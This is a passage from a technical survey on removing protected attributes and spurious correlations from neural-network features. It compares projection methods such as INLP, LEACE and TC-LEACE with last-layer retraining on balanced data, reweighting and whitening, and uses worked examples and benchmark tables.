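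A ridge penalty works better, because using a small feature requires a large weight. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) likewise finds that such a penalty can reduce a linear model's reliance on a rare unwanted feature and improve its accuracy, though only under some conditions. Shrinking the feature and penalising the weights work only in combination. The table shows that when the attribute's feature is large, ridge makes the head rely on it more.

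Standardising the features, or rescaling each one to the same variance, is common practice and undoes the shrinking completely. *RAPTOR* (2026), a method for training probes, standardises features before applying a ridge penalty so that a few high-variance ones don't dominate.

Real heads usually fall somewhere in between. Most use the logistic loss, which may have no finite minimum when a linear head can separate the training data perfectly. The result then depends on how training proceeds, and therefore on the scale of the features. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) tested this on frozen features from an image network by rescaling only the part that doesn't separate the class averages. A linear classifier without regularisation became substantially worse, whereas under the exact argument it would have compensated for the rescaling.

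The digit results don't show whether FairKL removes colour or only shrinks it. Barbano and colleagues train a separate linear classifier on the finished features, which could scale colour back up, and it still reaches 90.5% accuracy. But if the features show the digit clearly, the classifier doesn't need colour, just as the two-feature head ignores the attribute when there is no noise.

Nicollier and colleagues did test directly for colour after matching the distributions, and 70% to 74% of the time they could still predict which of two background colours an image had. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which relies on distances and so can miss a feature that has only shrunk, and a linear probe might have predicted the colour more accurately.

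## The case for projecting the attribute out of the features

Projection deletes the trace of the attribute from the features exactly, whereas a penalty on distances can leave a small trace that a later head can scale back up. The method applies a fixed linear map to the features of a trained encoder, removing the directions correlated with the attribute before any head is trained on the features. The encoder stays frozen, as in RNF. Projection also comes with a proof that covers every linear head, including those that other people train later for other tasks.

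### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the features.
2. Project the features onto the classifier's *nullspace*, the set of vectors that it scores as zero. For a binary attribute, this deletes one direction.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left and repeat, until no classifier does better than always guessing the more common attribute value.
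4. Keep the encoder frozen and retrain the last layer on the projected features.

One round of projection is rarely enough, because many directions each carry part of the information about the attribute. On a set of word vectors, a linear classifier could at first tell "male" from "female" words with 100% accuracy. Removing ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "he" and "she", reduced its accuracy only to 80.7%, while ten rounds of iterative nullspace projection (INLP) reduced it to 54.4% and 35 rounds to 49.3%.

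Ravfogel and colleagues made an important change for fair classification. In each round, they train the classifier that predicts gender only on people who share one randomly chosen label, such as "nurse", because features can be free of gender information across a whole data set and still reveal gender among the nurses.

In the two-feature example, a least-squares classifier for the attribute uses only the second feature, so the first round deletes that feature whether the classifiers train on everyone or on one label at a time. The remaining feature is y + noise, and its sign matches the attribute 77.3% of the time because the label is correlated with the attribute. If the classifiers train on everyone, the next round deletes this feature too, leaving nothing to predict the label from. If they train on one label at a time, nothing more is removed, and a head on the remaining feature predicts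 the label correctly 84.1% of the time in every group.

Results on real data are less clear-cut. The table shows results for predicting tweet sentiment, with dialect as the attribute. Each cell gives the figure for standard training, then the figure for INLP.

| Share of tweets that follow the correlation | Accuracy | True-positive gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% → 75% | 19 → 16 points |
| 60% | 78% → 74% | 29 → 22 points |
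| 70% | 81% → 66% | 38 → 24 points |
| 80% | 84% → 67% | 45 → 15 points |

Accuracy with standard training rises with the correlation, so the test tweets apparently have it too. Some of the accuracy that INLP loses therefore came from dialect. But a classifier that ignored dialect should score about 75% in every row, and INLP falls eight or nine points short of that in the last two rows, so it must also have destroyed information about sentiment. The projection method in Shen and colleagues' comparison, on a similar task, barely reduced the gap.

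INLP did better on a set of 393,423 short biographies covering 28 professions. Shen and colleagues' own contrastive loss made no difference on this kind of task. With features from BERT, a pretrained language model, INLP roughly halved the gap in true-positive rate between men and women, from 18.4 points to 9.5. Accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2% after up to 300 rounds.

Many rounds of projection may be unnecessary. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) removed only the direction connecting the two groups' average vectors. This hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed other relations between words less.

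### LEACE and the zero-covariance condition

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, explain why one direction can be enough. They prove that these conditions are equivalent:

- No linear classifier can predict the attribute with a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss.
- The average representation is the same for every attribute value.
- Every feature has zero covariance with the attribute.
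- Every linear score has the same average for every attribute value.

Features that meet these conditions are *linearly guarded*. The proof relies on the fact that, with a convex loss, spreading scores out around their average cannot lower the expected loss. A linear classifier therefore does no better on the real data than it would if every man's features were replaced by the average for men and every woman's by the average for women. If those two averages are the same, the classifier cannot use the features to predict gender.

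Many projections satisfy the conditions. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that moves the representations least, in mean squared distance. For a binary attribute, one can compute it by fitting a linear regression that guesses the attribute from the features, and then subtracting from each feature the part that varies with the guess:

r(z) = z − (g − average of g) × Cov(z, a) / Var(g)

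Here g is the regression's prediction, and Cov(z, a) is the vector of covariances between the features and the attribute. Fitting the map requires only averages and covariances, so there is no iterative training, and applying it doesn't require anyone's attribute value. It also removes far less than INLP. To erase information about 18 parts of speech from BERT, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP deleted 360 and still left some of the information behind.

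Belrose and colleagues also tested LEACE on the biographies. It reduced the true-positive gap from 19.8 points to 8.4, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they refitted the profession classifier on the erased features, the gap rose to 15.8 points and accuracy rose by 0.8 points. The refitted classifier was still linear, so the guarantee evidently doesn't rule out every way a linear classifier can treat men and women differently.

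### LEACE in the two-feature example

In the two-feature example, the regression's guess is perfect, because the second feature is exactly 3a. So g = a, with a variance of 1, and the covariances with the attribute are 0.8 for the first feature and 3 for the second. LEACE subtracts 0.8a and 3a, which gives

r(z) = (y − 0.8a + noise, 0)

LEACE removes the second feature, as intended. But the first feature, which contained nothing about the attribute beyond what the label implies, now contains the attribute with a minus sign. People with a = +1 mostly have the label +1, so their average on the first feature was 0.8, and everyone else's was −0.8. Zero covariance requires equal averages, so LEACE lowers the first group's values and raises the other group's.

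| Removal of the attribute | Bias-aligned | Bias-conflicting | Overall | Parity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard head) | 99.9% | 11.1% | 91% | 0.01 |
| Across the whole population (LEACE) | 57.9% | 96.4% | 61.8% | 0.905 |
| Within each label | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 0.29 |

A least-squares head on the LEACE features gives the remaining feature a weight of 0.265, the same weight the standard head gave the label's feature. The attribute's weight in the score goes from +0.588 to −0.212, so the head now uses the attribute in reverse. The error-rate gaps also reverse, with a true-positive rate of 57.9% for a = +1 and 96.4% for a = −1. Fair Mixup's parity penalty, at full strength, led to the same head.

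Decisions can therefore still depend on the attribute even when no linear classifier can recover it. The guarantee applies to averages over everyone with the same attribute value, whatever their label. Even demographic parity holds exactly only for the average score, which is zero for both attribute values here. The rates of favourable decisions are 52.5% and 47.5% because the scores are distributed differently around that average.

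### The least error that parity allows

We can use the bound on error rates from the first section to tell whether the drop from 84.1% to 61.8% is a defect of LEACE or unavoidable for any method that comes this close to parity. Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove the bound in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*.

Each mistake changes a group's number of favourable predictions by one, so the group's error rate can't be smaller than the difference between its base rate and its rate of favourable predictions. The two groups have base rates of 90% and 10%, and with LEACE their rates of favourable predictions are 52.5% and 47.5%. The parity gap is therefore 5 points, but the error rate in each group must be at least 37.5%.

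The head's error rate is 38.2% for each attribute value, less than a point above this minimum. No classifier with the same parity gap could be more than 62.5% accurate in the example, however good its features. Almost all the lost accuracy is therefore due to parity, and a better projection with the same aim would recover almost none of it.

The bound weights both groups equally, whatever their sizes. If one group is small, the overall error rate may look low even though most of the errors occur in that group.

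*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) considers a different aim, *accuracy parity*, which requires equal error rates for the two attribute values and allows a perfect classifier. Accuracy parity is too weak to help here, though, because even the standard head satisfies it in the example.

### Removing the attribute within each label

The alternative is to make the averages equal only among people with the same label. RNF does something similar by averaging pairs that share a label, and INLP by training each classifier on examples with one label. He, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the same restriction to LEACE in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* and prove that the two aims conflict.

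Equalised odds and demographic parity conflict for the same reason. If a useful linear score has the same average for men and women within each label, its overall average still differs between them whenever their base rates do. LEACE cancels that difference, which makes the average score differ between men and women with the same label. In the example, the two labels are 2 apart on the first feature and the base rates differ by 0.8, so the shift needed to cancel the difference is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. This is the distance that −0.8a creates between the attribute values.

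Anyone who knows the label can also use this shift to infer the attribute. If two people have the same label but different attribute values, the one with a = −1 will have the higher LEACE feature 87% of the time.

Their own method, TC-LEACE, computes the covariance between features and attribute separately for each label and deletes only those directions, at most two for a binary label and attribute. In the example, both covariances point along the second feature. The map leaves the first feature unchanged and replaces the second with 1.2 times the first, so the second adds no information. Any sensible linear head then reaches 84.1% in every group. TC-LEACE corresponds to equalised odds, as LEACE does to demographic parity.

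He et al. compared the two on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute is whether the image shows a chest tube, which is a treatment for it. Their concern is privacy, since a tube reveals a patient's medical history, but classifiers are also known to use tubes as a shortcut. About 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. The figures below are AUROCs. An AUROC is the chance that a random positive gets a higher score than a random negative, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

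| | Untouched features | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear head | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, non-linear head | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube among images with the same diagnosis, linear classifier | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube among images with the same diagnosis, better of linear and non-linear | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

The linear head loses 0.176 with LEACE and 0.042 with TC-LEACE, while the tube is about equally detectable within each diagnosis. The errors also match the example. After LEACE, collapsed lungs with a tube, which follow the correlation, become harder to detect than those without one.

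LEACE left information about the tube in the features that the usual audits did not detect. On the data used to fit the map, a linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5, as the proof guarantees. Non-linear classifiers scored up to 0.804 on new images, but predicting the tube from the diagnosis alone scores 0.886, so an auditor might conclude that the features reveal nothing more about the tube than the diagnosis does. Only the comparison within each diagnosis showed that they reveal more.

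One limit of TC-LEACE is that it had to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from about 100 images, because very few show a tube without a collapsed lung. Another is that choosing it over LEACE makes little difference when label and attribute are nearly independent. On 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, most of them only weakly correlated, its advantage over LEACE did not pass the significance test that He and colleagues had set in advance. In the most strongly correlated third of the pairs, TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of the loss that LEACE caused in comparisons between images with different attribute values.

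### Preserving the label's covariance

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proposes a projection called SPLICE (SPLINCE in later papers). It keeps LEACE's guarantee by setting the features' covariance with the attribute to zero, and protects the label's signal by leaving their covariance with the label unchanged.

A theorem in the SPLICE paper limits this benefit. If two projections delete the same directions, a linear head refitted without a penalty on its weights makes the same predictions after either. This applies to SPLICE and LEACE, which delete the same directions and differ only in where they map what remains.

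In the two-feature example, SPLICE preserves the covariance with the label but does not improve accuracy. Its output is the LEACE feature multiplied by 2.78 in the first position and by 6.67 in the second. This restores the original covariances of 1 and 2.4, but it also scales the noise and the unwanted −0.8a by the same factors, so accuracy is still 61.8%. On the X-rays, He and colleagues found that the two projections differed by at most 0.009 for refitted linear heads.

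The choice of projection does matter if the head has a penalty on its weights or isn't refitted at all. Holstege and colleagues tested the penalised case on biographies and toxic comments, using test sets without the correlation. As they strengthened the correlation in the training data, SPLICE became more accurate than LEACE, both on average and in the worst group.

They tested the other case on Llama language models, because retraining the last layer of such a model takes a lot of compute. The prompts mention professions, and the models continue the prompts with "he" or "she". Some professions are male by definition ("waiter" as opposed to "waitress") and others only by stereotype ("plumber"). Each figure in the table is the factor that multiplies the odds of "he" over "she" when the profession's score rises by one unit, so 1 means the score has no influence.

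| Model | Projection | Stereotype | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| Llama 2 7B | LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| Llama 2 7B | SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| Llama 3 8B | LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| Llama 3 8B | SPLICE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

Both projections remove the stereotype's influence and slightly reverse it. SPLICE keeps more of the factual signal, but on Llama 2 it amplifies that signal, much as in the example. Whether amplifying it is an improvement depends on what the model is for.

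### What a linear guarantee leaves open

Even for linear heads, the guarantee covers scores and losses but not the decisions a classifier makes by applying a threshold to its scores. In the earlier averaging example, the features u and v have the same sign for men and opposite signs for women. Both genders average (0, 0), so these features are already linearly guarded and LEACE leaves them unchanged. But a linear head that accepts everyone whose u + v is above 1 would accept half of the men and none of the women.

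*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) proves a guarantee for decisions under a stronger condition. If both attribute values are equally common and no linear threshold rule can predict the attribute with accuracy more than ε above chance, then the parity gap of any binary linear head is at most 2ε. For u and v, a threshold rule can predict gender correctly 75% of the time, so ε is 25 points and the gap can reach 50 points, as it does for the head above. In the two-feature example after LEACE, the best threshold rule is right 52.5% of the time, so the gap can be at most 5 points, which is the actual gap.

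With more than two classes, this protection disappears. A four-class head can give each corner of the (u, v) square its own label, which then reveals the person's gender with certainty. After a projection that hid gender from linear classifiers on the BERT biographies, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell trained heads with four to eight classes to reveal it, and found ones whose outputs recovered almost all the information about gender. An ordinary profession classifier isn't trained to reveal gender, so it may leak much less. Still, such leakage may partly explain why the gap returned when Belrose and colleagues refitted their 28-class head.

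Non-linear classifiers are a larger problem. On the word vectors where INLP had reduced linear classifiers to guessing, a network with one hidden layer still identified gender 85.0% of the time. On CelebA after LEACE, He and colleagues measured average AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.55 for linear classifiers on new images and between 0.86 and 0.90 for non-linear ones. A guarantee against linear classifiers therefore offers little protection if the head has hidden layers.

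### Non-linear erasure

Belrose and colleagues suspected that no general method could hide an attribute from every non-linear classifier without damaging the rest of the features. They argued that erasing information is probably at least as hard as extracting it, and that in the worst case the features could encode the attribute like a cipher. Two years later, *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), whose method learns projections that match the groups' distributions, still described the problem as largely open.

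Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, remove the attribute gradually with a method called Obliviator. *MANCE* (2026) describes Obliviator as expanding the features into a large set of non-linear ones and repeatedly deleting the directions that best predict the attribute. Working in small steps lets Akbari and colleagues track how much task accuracy is lost as they erase more of the attribute. They report a better trade-off between erasure and accuracy than earlier methods, and a smaller loss of accuracy on features from more capable models, which separate different kinds of information more cleanly.

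*MANCE* addresses the damage from such edits by restricting each change so that the edited representation still looks like one the encoder could have produced. It can be added to any earlier erasure method.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) offers a guarantee that even non-linear classifiers cannot recover the attribute. The method trains a new representation to be independent of the attribute, together with a decoder that must reconstruct the original features from this representation and the attribute value. The reconstruction requirement preserves the other information in the features. The guarantee depends on how well the training works, because a network reaches exact independence only in theory.

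The two kinds of removal still conflict. If the features are fully independent of the attribute, every classifier head satisfies demographic parity, and Zhao and Gordon's bound applies in full. In the two-feature example, this limits accuracy to 60%, which is less than LEACE achieves with its imperfect erasure.

### Race and gender directions in hiring decisions

Projection harms performance least when the label and attribute are unrelated in the data used to find the directions. Karvonen and Marks (2025) provide an example in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave language models real résumés from the IT sector and asked whether to interview each candidate, changing only the names to signal race and gender. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate.

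With short prompts, the models showed almost no bias. When Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a company's name and culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups. Any bias favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. It appeared in both open models and commercial models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. The models' written reasoning gave neutral-sounding justifications that didn't reveal the bias.

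They then edited the internal activations of open models while the models were running. For each layer and each attribute, the steps are:

1. Average the activations over texts about each of the two groups, for example Black and White people.
2. Take the difference between the averages, divide each component by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This is the attribute's direction.
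3. Find the midpoint between the two averages along this direction.
4. Move every new activation to that midpoint along the direction, and leave the rest of it unchanged.

Moving the component to the midpoint was important because setting it to zero, as a plain projection does, damaged some models so badly that they no longer gave valid answers.

After the edit, the difference in interview rates was typically below 1 point and always below 2.5 points. The edit also worked when names were removed and the only clue to race was a college affiliation, such as Morehouse College (a historically Black institution) or Emory University.

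The side effects were small. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than half a point for Gemma-2 and Mistral and by 1 to 3.7 points for the Gemma-3 models. In settings without bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points.

The experiment's design helps explain these results. The directions came from synthetic scenarios in which only the demographic details vary, so the difference between the averages should contain little besides race or gender. In the two-feature example, balanced data of this kind would give a difference of (0, 6) instead of (1.6, 6). Deleting the (0, 6) direction removes the second feature and leaves the first alone, so removal across the population and removal within each label become equivalent. The test résumés were also identical across groups, so base rates did not differ and parity did not require a loss of accuracy. An employer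 whose applicant groups differ in recorded qualifications would still face the conflict over what counts as fair, though directions learned from balanced data would at least not add a correction in the opposite direction.

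## The case that balanced data does the work

Balanced data helps explain why projection did so little damage in the hiring study, and some researchers think it also explains much of the other remedies' success. In their view, a classifier head stops using an attribute once every group has equal weight in its training data, and averaging representations or training invariant features then adds little.

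### Deep Feature Reweighting

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, make the simplest case for this view with a method called Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR):

1. Train the whole network in the standard way on the biased data.
2. Freeze the encoder and discard the last layer.
3. From held-out data with recorded attributes, keep the whole of the smallest group and draw equally many random samples from each of the others.
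4. Fit a logistic regression to the frozen features of this balanced set.

They repeat the last two steps ten times with different draws and average the weights. The table gives worst-group accuracy. Its second row is for networks trained from the start on a balanced subset of the training data. Group DRO trains for the group with the highest loss.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA (blond hair) | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
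|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Standard training, balanced subset | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | – |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

DFR roughly matches group DRO except on MultiNLI, although group DRO trains the whole network and needs the attribute of every training sample. Training on a balanced subset from the start also closes most of the gap on the two image sets. It does worse on MultiNLI, probably because it discards most of the data the encoder could have learned from.

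DFR can work only if the encoder has learned the relevant features, and Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether it had. They trained a network on Waterbirds images in which every bird had its usual background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% on images with a plain grey background. A network trained on balanced backgrounds scored 94.7% on the grey ones, so the biased network had learned to recognise birds almost as well.

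The retraining data should be new to the network as well as balanced. When Kirichenko and colleagues took the balanced set from the training data, DFR reached 90.2% on Waterbirds and 80.7% on CelebA, which is 2.7 and 7.6 points lower than with new data. A likely reason is that the network has memorised its training samples, so their features look cleaner than those of new samples.

### Balanced pairs with and without averaging

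On balanced data, the label and attribute in the two-feature example agree only half the time. The product ya then averages 0, and so do z₁z₂ and z₂y. The two least-squares equations separate:

2w₁ = 1

9w₂ = 0

The weights are 0.5 and 0, and accuracy is 84.1% in every group, the same as with ideal neutralisation. Balancing has an advantage over neutralisation here because it determines the second weight, so the result doesn't depend on where that weight starts.

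RNF's pairs already balance gender within each label, which is enough to break the link between gender and income, even though low earners still outnumber high earners by about three to one on Adult. To test whether averaging adds anything, one could train two heads on the same pairs from the same starting weights, one on the averaged representations and the other on the two separate ones.

This experiment needs a second comparison because RNF trains the head on the teacher's predictions, while DFR trains it on the recorded labels. The table shows the two-feature example's predictions for bias-conflicting samples. The averaged version includes a little of RNF's smoothness penalty.

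| Input to the head | Recorded labels as targets | Teacher's scores as targets |
|---|---|---|
| Separate representations | 84.1% | 11.1% |
| Averaged representations | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Averaging adds nothing when the classifier is trained on recorded labels. When it is trained on the teacher's scores instead, balancing the data doesn't help on its own, because a copy of the teacher fits those scores perfectly however the groups are weighted. Softening the predictions doesn't change this, since the teacher's decisions stay the same.

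So RNF can't just be a form of balancing, at least if the heads train to convergence. It could still be true that a practitioner with recorded labels would do just as well without the teacher and the averaging. The results of Qi and colleagues fit this, since their balanced head, trained on recorded labels, beat RNF on all three data sets.

### Why retraining seemed to work without balance

In 2023, LaBonte and colleagues reported that retraining the last layer helped the worst group even when the held-out data was as unbalanced as the training data. This seemed to contradict the balance explanation, and Hill and colleagues set out to explain the "free lunch".

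Their first hypothesis was *neural collapse*, in which the features of all training samples in a class converge towards the class average. The largest group dominates that average, so a head trained on collapsed features would be biased. Held-out features don't collapse, and retraining the head on them might produce the *max-margin* classifier, which keeps the closest samples as far as possible from the decision boundary. In some settings, theory links this classifier to good worst-group accuracy.

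The evidence went against each step. Hill and colleagues measured the ratio of feature spread within classes to feature spread between classes. The ratio dropped at first, then stayed roughly constant, even when they trained for more than three times the usual number of steps. It was similar on training and held-out data. The retrained heads were still some way from the max-margin classifier after ten times the usual training. A group's smallest margin was also a poor predictor of its test accuracy, with correlations of about 0.28 on Waterbirds and around zero on CivilComments.

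They then varied the balance directly, setting the ratio of minority to majority samples to values between 0.05 and 1, separately for the training data and the held-out data, while keeping the amount of data in each stage constant. The comparison network was also trained on the held-out samples, so retraining did not have the advantage of more data. Retraining clearly helped only when the held-out data was better balanced than the training data, and it hurt when the held-out data was worse balanced.

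The worst-group accuracy of retrained heads also correlated with that of fully trained networks. The average correlation was above 0.99 on CivilComments and 0.93 on Waterbirds, but weaker on MultiNLI (0.80) and CelebA (0.74), and each coefficient covers only five ratios. The intervention is stronger evidence than these correlations because it changed the balance of the data while holding the amount fixed.

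Hill and colleagues attribute the improvement from retraining on held-out data to two features of the earlier experiments. On CelebA and CivilComments, the original networks were trained with repeated samples from the rarer class, which lowers worst-group accuracy on these data sets and leaves more room for retraining to improve it. On Waterbirds, the held-out data came from a validation set that is better balanced than the training set.

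Balancing the classes can also balance the groups a little. In CelebA's training set, blond men make up 0.9% of all photographs but 5.7% of the photographs of blond people. If the blond and non-blond classes get equal total weight, blond men's share of that total rises from 0.9% to 2.9%.

### Balancing by weights instead of samples

Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), which Qiu and colleagues introduced in 2023, retrains the last layer on unbalanced held-out data and computes its weights without the attribute. Sample i gets a weight proportional to

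β_y × exp(−γp_i)

where p_i is the original network's probability for the correct label, β_y is one divided by the size of the class, and γ sets how much extra weight hard samples get. Hill and colleagues argue that this is group balancing in effect, because the samples that a biased network gets wrong are mostly bias-conflicting.

In the two-feature example, a logistic teacher gives a p of 0.985 for a typical bias-aligned sample and 0.451 for a typical bias-conflicting one. At γ = 4.1, the bias-conflicting sample gets nine times as much weight, which offsets the nine-to-one imbalance. The correction is imperfect because bias-aligned samples that the teacher misclassifies due to noise also get extra weight. At γ = 0, AFR only balances the classes.

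Hong and Yang's Bias-Balanced loss corrects the network's scores without changing the samples. During training, it adds log p(y|a), the log of the label's frequency among people with attribute value a, to the score for each label, and it omits this term at test time. In the example, a logistic head's best score during training is 2z₁ + 2.197a, where 2.197 is the log of 9. The added term supplies 2.197a, so the head only has to learn 2z₁, which gives every group 84.1% accuracy.

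RAAN, the method of Qi and colleagues, also balances the groups, though less obviously. Each person i distributes one unit of weight among the people j who have the same label and the other attribute value, in proportion to exp(s_ij/τ), where s_ij is their cosine similarity. Each of the four groups gets the same total weight at every τ, so the similarities only move weight around within a group. As τ grows, the weights within each group become equal, each approaching one divided by the group's size. Qi and colleagues describe this limit as the ordinary average loss, which is true only when the groups are the same size.

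They tuned τ between 0.1 and 1.9 but didn't compare RAAN with its balanced limit, so their results don't show how much the similarities contribute. One of their experiments suggests that the similarities add little to worst-group accuracy. They trained logistic regressions on frozen embeddings of online comments, then tested them on comments where the link between toxicity and a demographic group was reversed. Across four demographic groups, worst-group accuracy was 35% to 56% with standard training, 62% to 65% with group DRO and 63% to 67% with RAAN. However, RAAN had a clearly smaller equalised-odds gap than group DRO.

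### How much weight the small groups need

"Balanced" suggests that a class with a quarter as many samples should get four times the weight per sample. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that this is too little when data is scarce. Let π₊ and π₋ be the shares of the rarer and the commoner class, and δ the number of features divided by the number of samples. For normally distributed features and squared error, the errors of the two classes are equal if the rarer class has the weight

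π₋/π₊ + (π₋/π₊ − 1) × δ/(2π₊ − δ)

With unlimited data, δ is 0 and the weight is the usual ratio. If the rarer class makes up 20% of the samples and there are five samples per feature, the weight should be 7 instead of 4. If δ exceeds 2π₊, which is 0.4 here, no weight makes the errors equal. With more features than samples, a head can often classify every training sample correctly whatever the weights. Earlier work found that weighting a common loss then doesn't change where training ends up.

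Under the same theory, weighting should beat discarding samples. At a class separation that Stromberg and colleagues use in their simulations, the formulas give a worst-class error of 5.5% for the best weight and 9.1% for equal-sized subsets. Hill and colleagues found the opposite on CelebA, where DFR with balanced subsets consistently beat DFR with weights or repeated samples. The theory may not apply there, because it covers classes, not groups within classes, and assumes equal noise in all directions.

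Using this weight in practice also depends on how one counts features. Stromberg and colleagues count only the directions that carry 99% of the variance, which leaves three directions for hair texture on CelebA. With 20 retraining samples, the resulting weight gave much better worst-class accuracy than a weight set to the ratio of class sizes.

Weighting groups equally can give minority groups too much weight as well as too little. On MultiNLI, the worst-group accuracy of retrained heads fell as the groups approached equal size, and Hill and colleagues cite work showing that the best mix for this data set favours the majority groups.

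### Do heads prefer high-variance directions?

A rival explanation blames the geometry of the features. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, argue that linear heads favour directions in which the features vary a lot, and that unwanted attributes often lie in these directions. (Holstege and Wouters also worked on the SPLICE projection.)

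Their argument starts from the max-margin classifier. A logistic head without a penalty approaches it if the data is separable and training continues long enough. It has the smallest weights for which

y(w·z) ≥ 1 for every sample

A feature with a large spread needs only a small weight to reach 1, so it is cheap to use. Write λ_k for the variance in direction k, and v_k for how much that direction contributes to the head's scores. The classifier then minimises

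Σ v_k²/λ_k

In the two-feature example, the attribute's feature has a variance of 9, so a head can rely on it with a ninth of the squared weight it would need if the feature were just a. A penalty on squared weights also favours this feature, so the argument doesn't depend on heads reaching the max-margin solution, which Hill and colleagues found they rarely do.

*Whitening* removes the preference by centring the features, then rotating and rescaling them so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no two features are correlated. Standardising is weaker because it rescales each feature but leaves the correlations. Both can be applied without knowing the attribute, or even that there is one.

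Holstege and colleagues trained classifier heads on frozen features without group labels, weighting classes equally on the image tasks. On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over untouched features and by 23.6 points over standardised ones. It also helped significantly on CelebA. On MultiNLI it made no significant difference, although the head shifted to lower-variance directions. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a "simple" feature in this sense, and that a classifier may need them to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

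Whitening can't remove a bias that comes from noise. In the two-feature example, a head with a ridge penalty of 1 classifies only 0.8% of bias-conflicting samples correctly. Whitening the features first raises this to 11.1%, the same as plain least squares, and no choice of penalty improves on it. Under the assumptions of the whitening paper's main theorem, the whitened head's weights on the label's feature and the attribute's feature also approach those of least squares. In the accompanying simulations, the label's feature has a tenth of the noise it has in the two-feature example, so least squares hardly uses the attribute.

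If geometry were the main problem, whitening should still help after balancing. When Holstege and colleagues added whitening to DFR and AFR, worst-group accuracy improved on Waterbirds, but the differences on CelebA and MultiNLI were not significant. They found that the heads from these methods mostly relied much less on high-variance directions even without whitening. Balancing therefore seems to provide most of the benefit of whitening, at least when there is enough balanced data. Whitening is more useful when there are no attribute labels to balance with.

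### Too few samples, or missing features

Waterbirds may be the exception because balanced data was so scarce. The validation set in these experiments contains 13 photographs of waterbirds on land, so a balanced subset has 52 images. In the two-feature example, 52 samples would typically be enough for a least-squares head to reach about 81% in its worst group. But ResNet-50, the network in these experiments, outputs 2,048 features, so a linear head can fit 52 images perfectly in infinitely many ways. The penalty and the geometry of the features determine which of these fits training produces.

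Balanced data also can't supply features that the encoder never learned. Most of the networks in this literature start from an encoder pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues tested how much this pretraining matters.

| Encoder | Waterbirds, DFR | CelebA, DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, then trained on the task | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Pretrained only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
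| Trained on the task only | 53.9% | 85.0% |

Without pretraining, balanced retraining raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 6.9% to 53.9%, which is little better than guessing between two classes. An encoder pretrained on ImageNet but not trained on the Waterbirds training set did far better. Much of DFR's success on this benchmark therefore comes from ImageNet pretraining, and training the encoder on the biased data adds only about four points. CelebA has more than thirty times as many training images, and there the encoder learned most of the useful features from the task itself.

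A very strong correlation can have the same effect as too little data. In a test on digits in five classes, each associated with a colour, a small network trained without that correlation had a worst-group accuracy of 94.5%. DFR reached 93.8% when colour and class matched 80% of the time, but only 80.4% when they matched 99.5% of the time. The second result is still a large improvement, because the network's worst-group accuracy was zero before retraining.

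Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that a network can learn key attributes and then discard them before its last layer. They retrain the classifier on features selected from all layers and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. The encoder stays frozen, so the result supports correcting the head, provided that the head receives features from earlier layers as well.

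Worst-group accuracy fell when Kirichenko and colleagues used the balanced validation set to train more than the linear head. It fell to 90.7% on Waterbirds and 83.0% on CelebA when they also retrained the last block of layers, and to 35.6% and 77.8% when they trained every layer from scratch. A few hundred or a few thousand balanced samples can correct a linear head but are far too few to train an encoder, which needs the large biased data set. Methods that change how the encoder learns from biased data, such as contrastive training, are therefore still useful where standard training leaves the relevant features weak or missing.

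## Does it matter that the features still encode the attribute?

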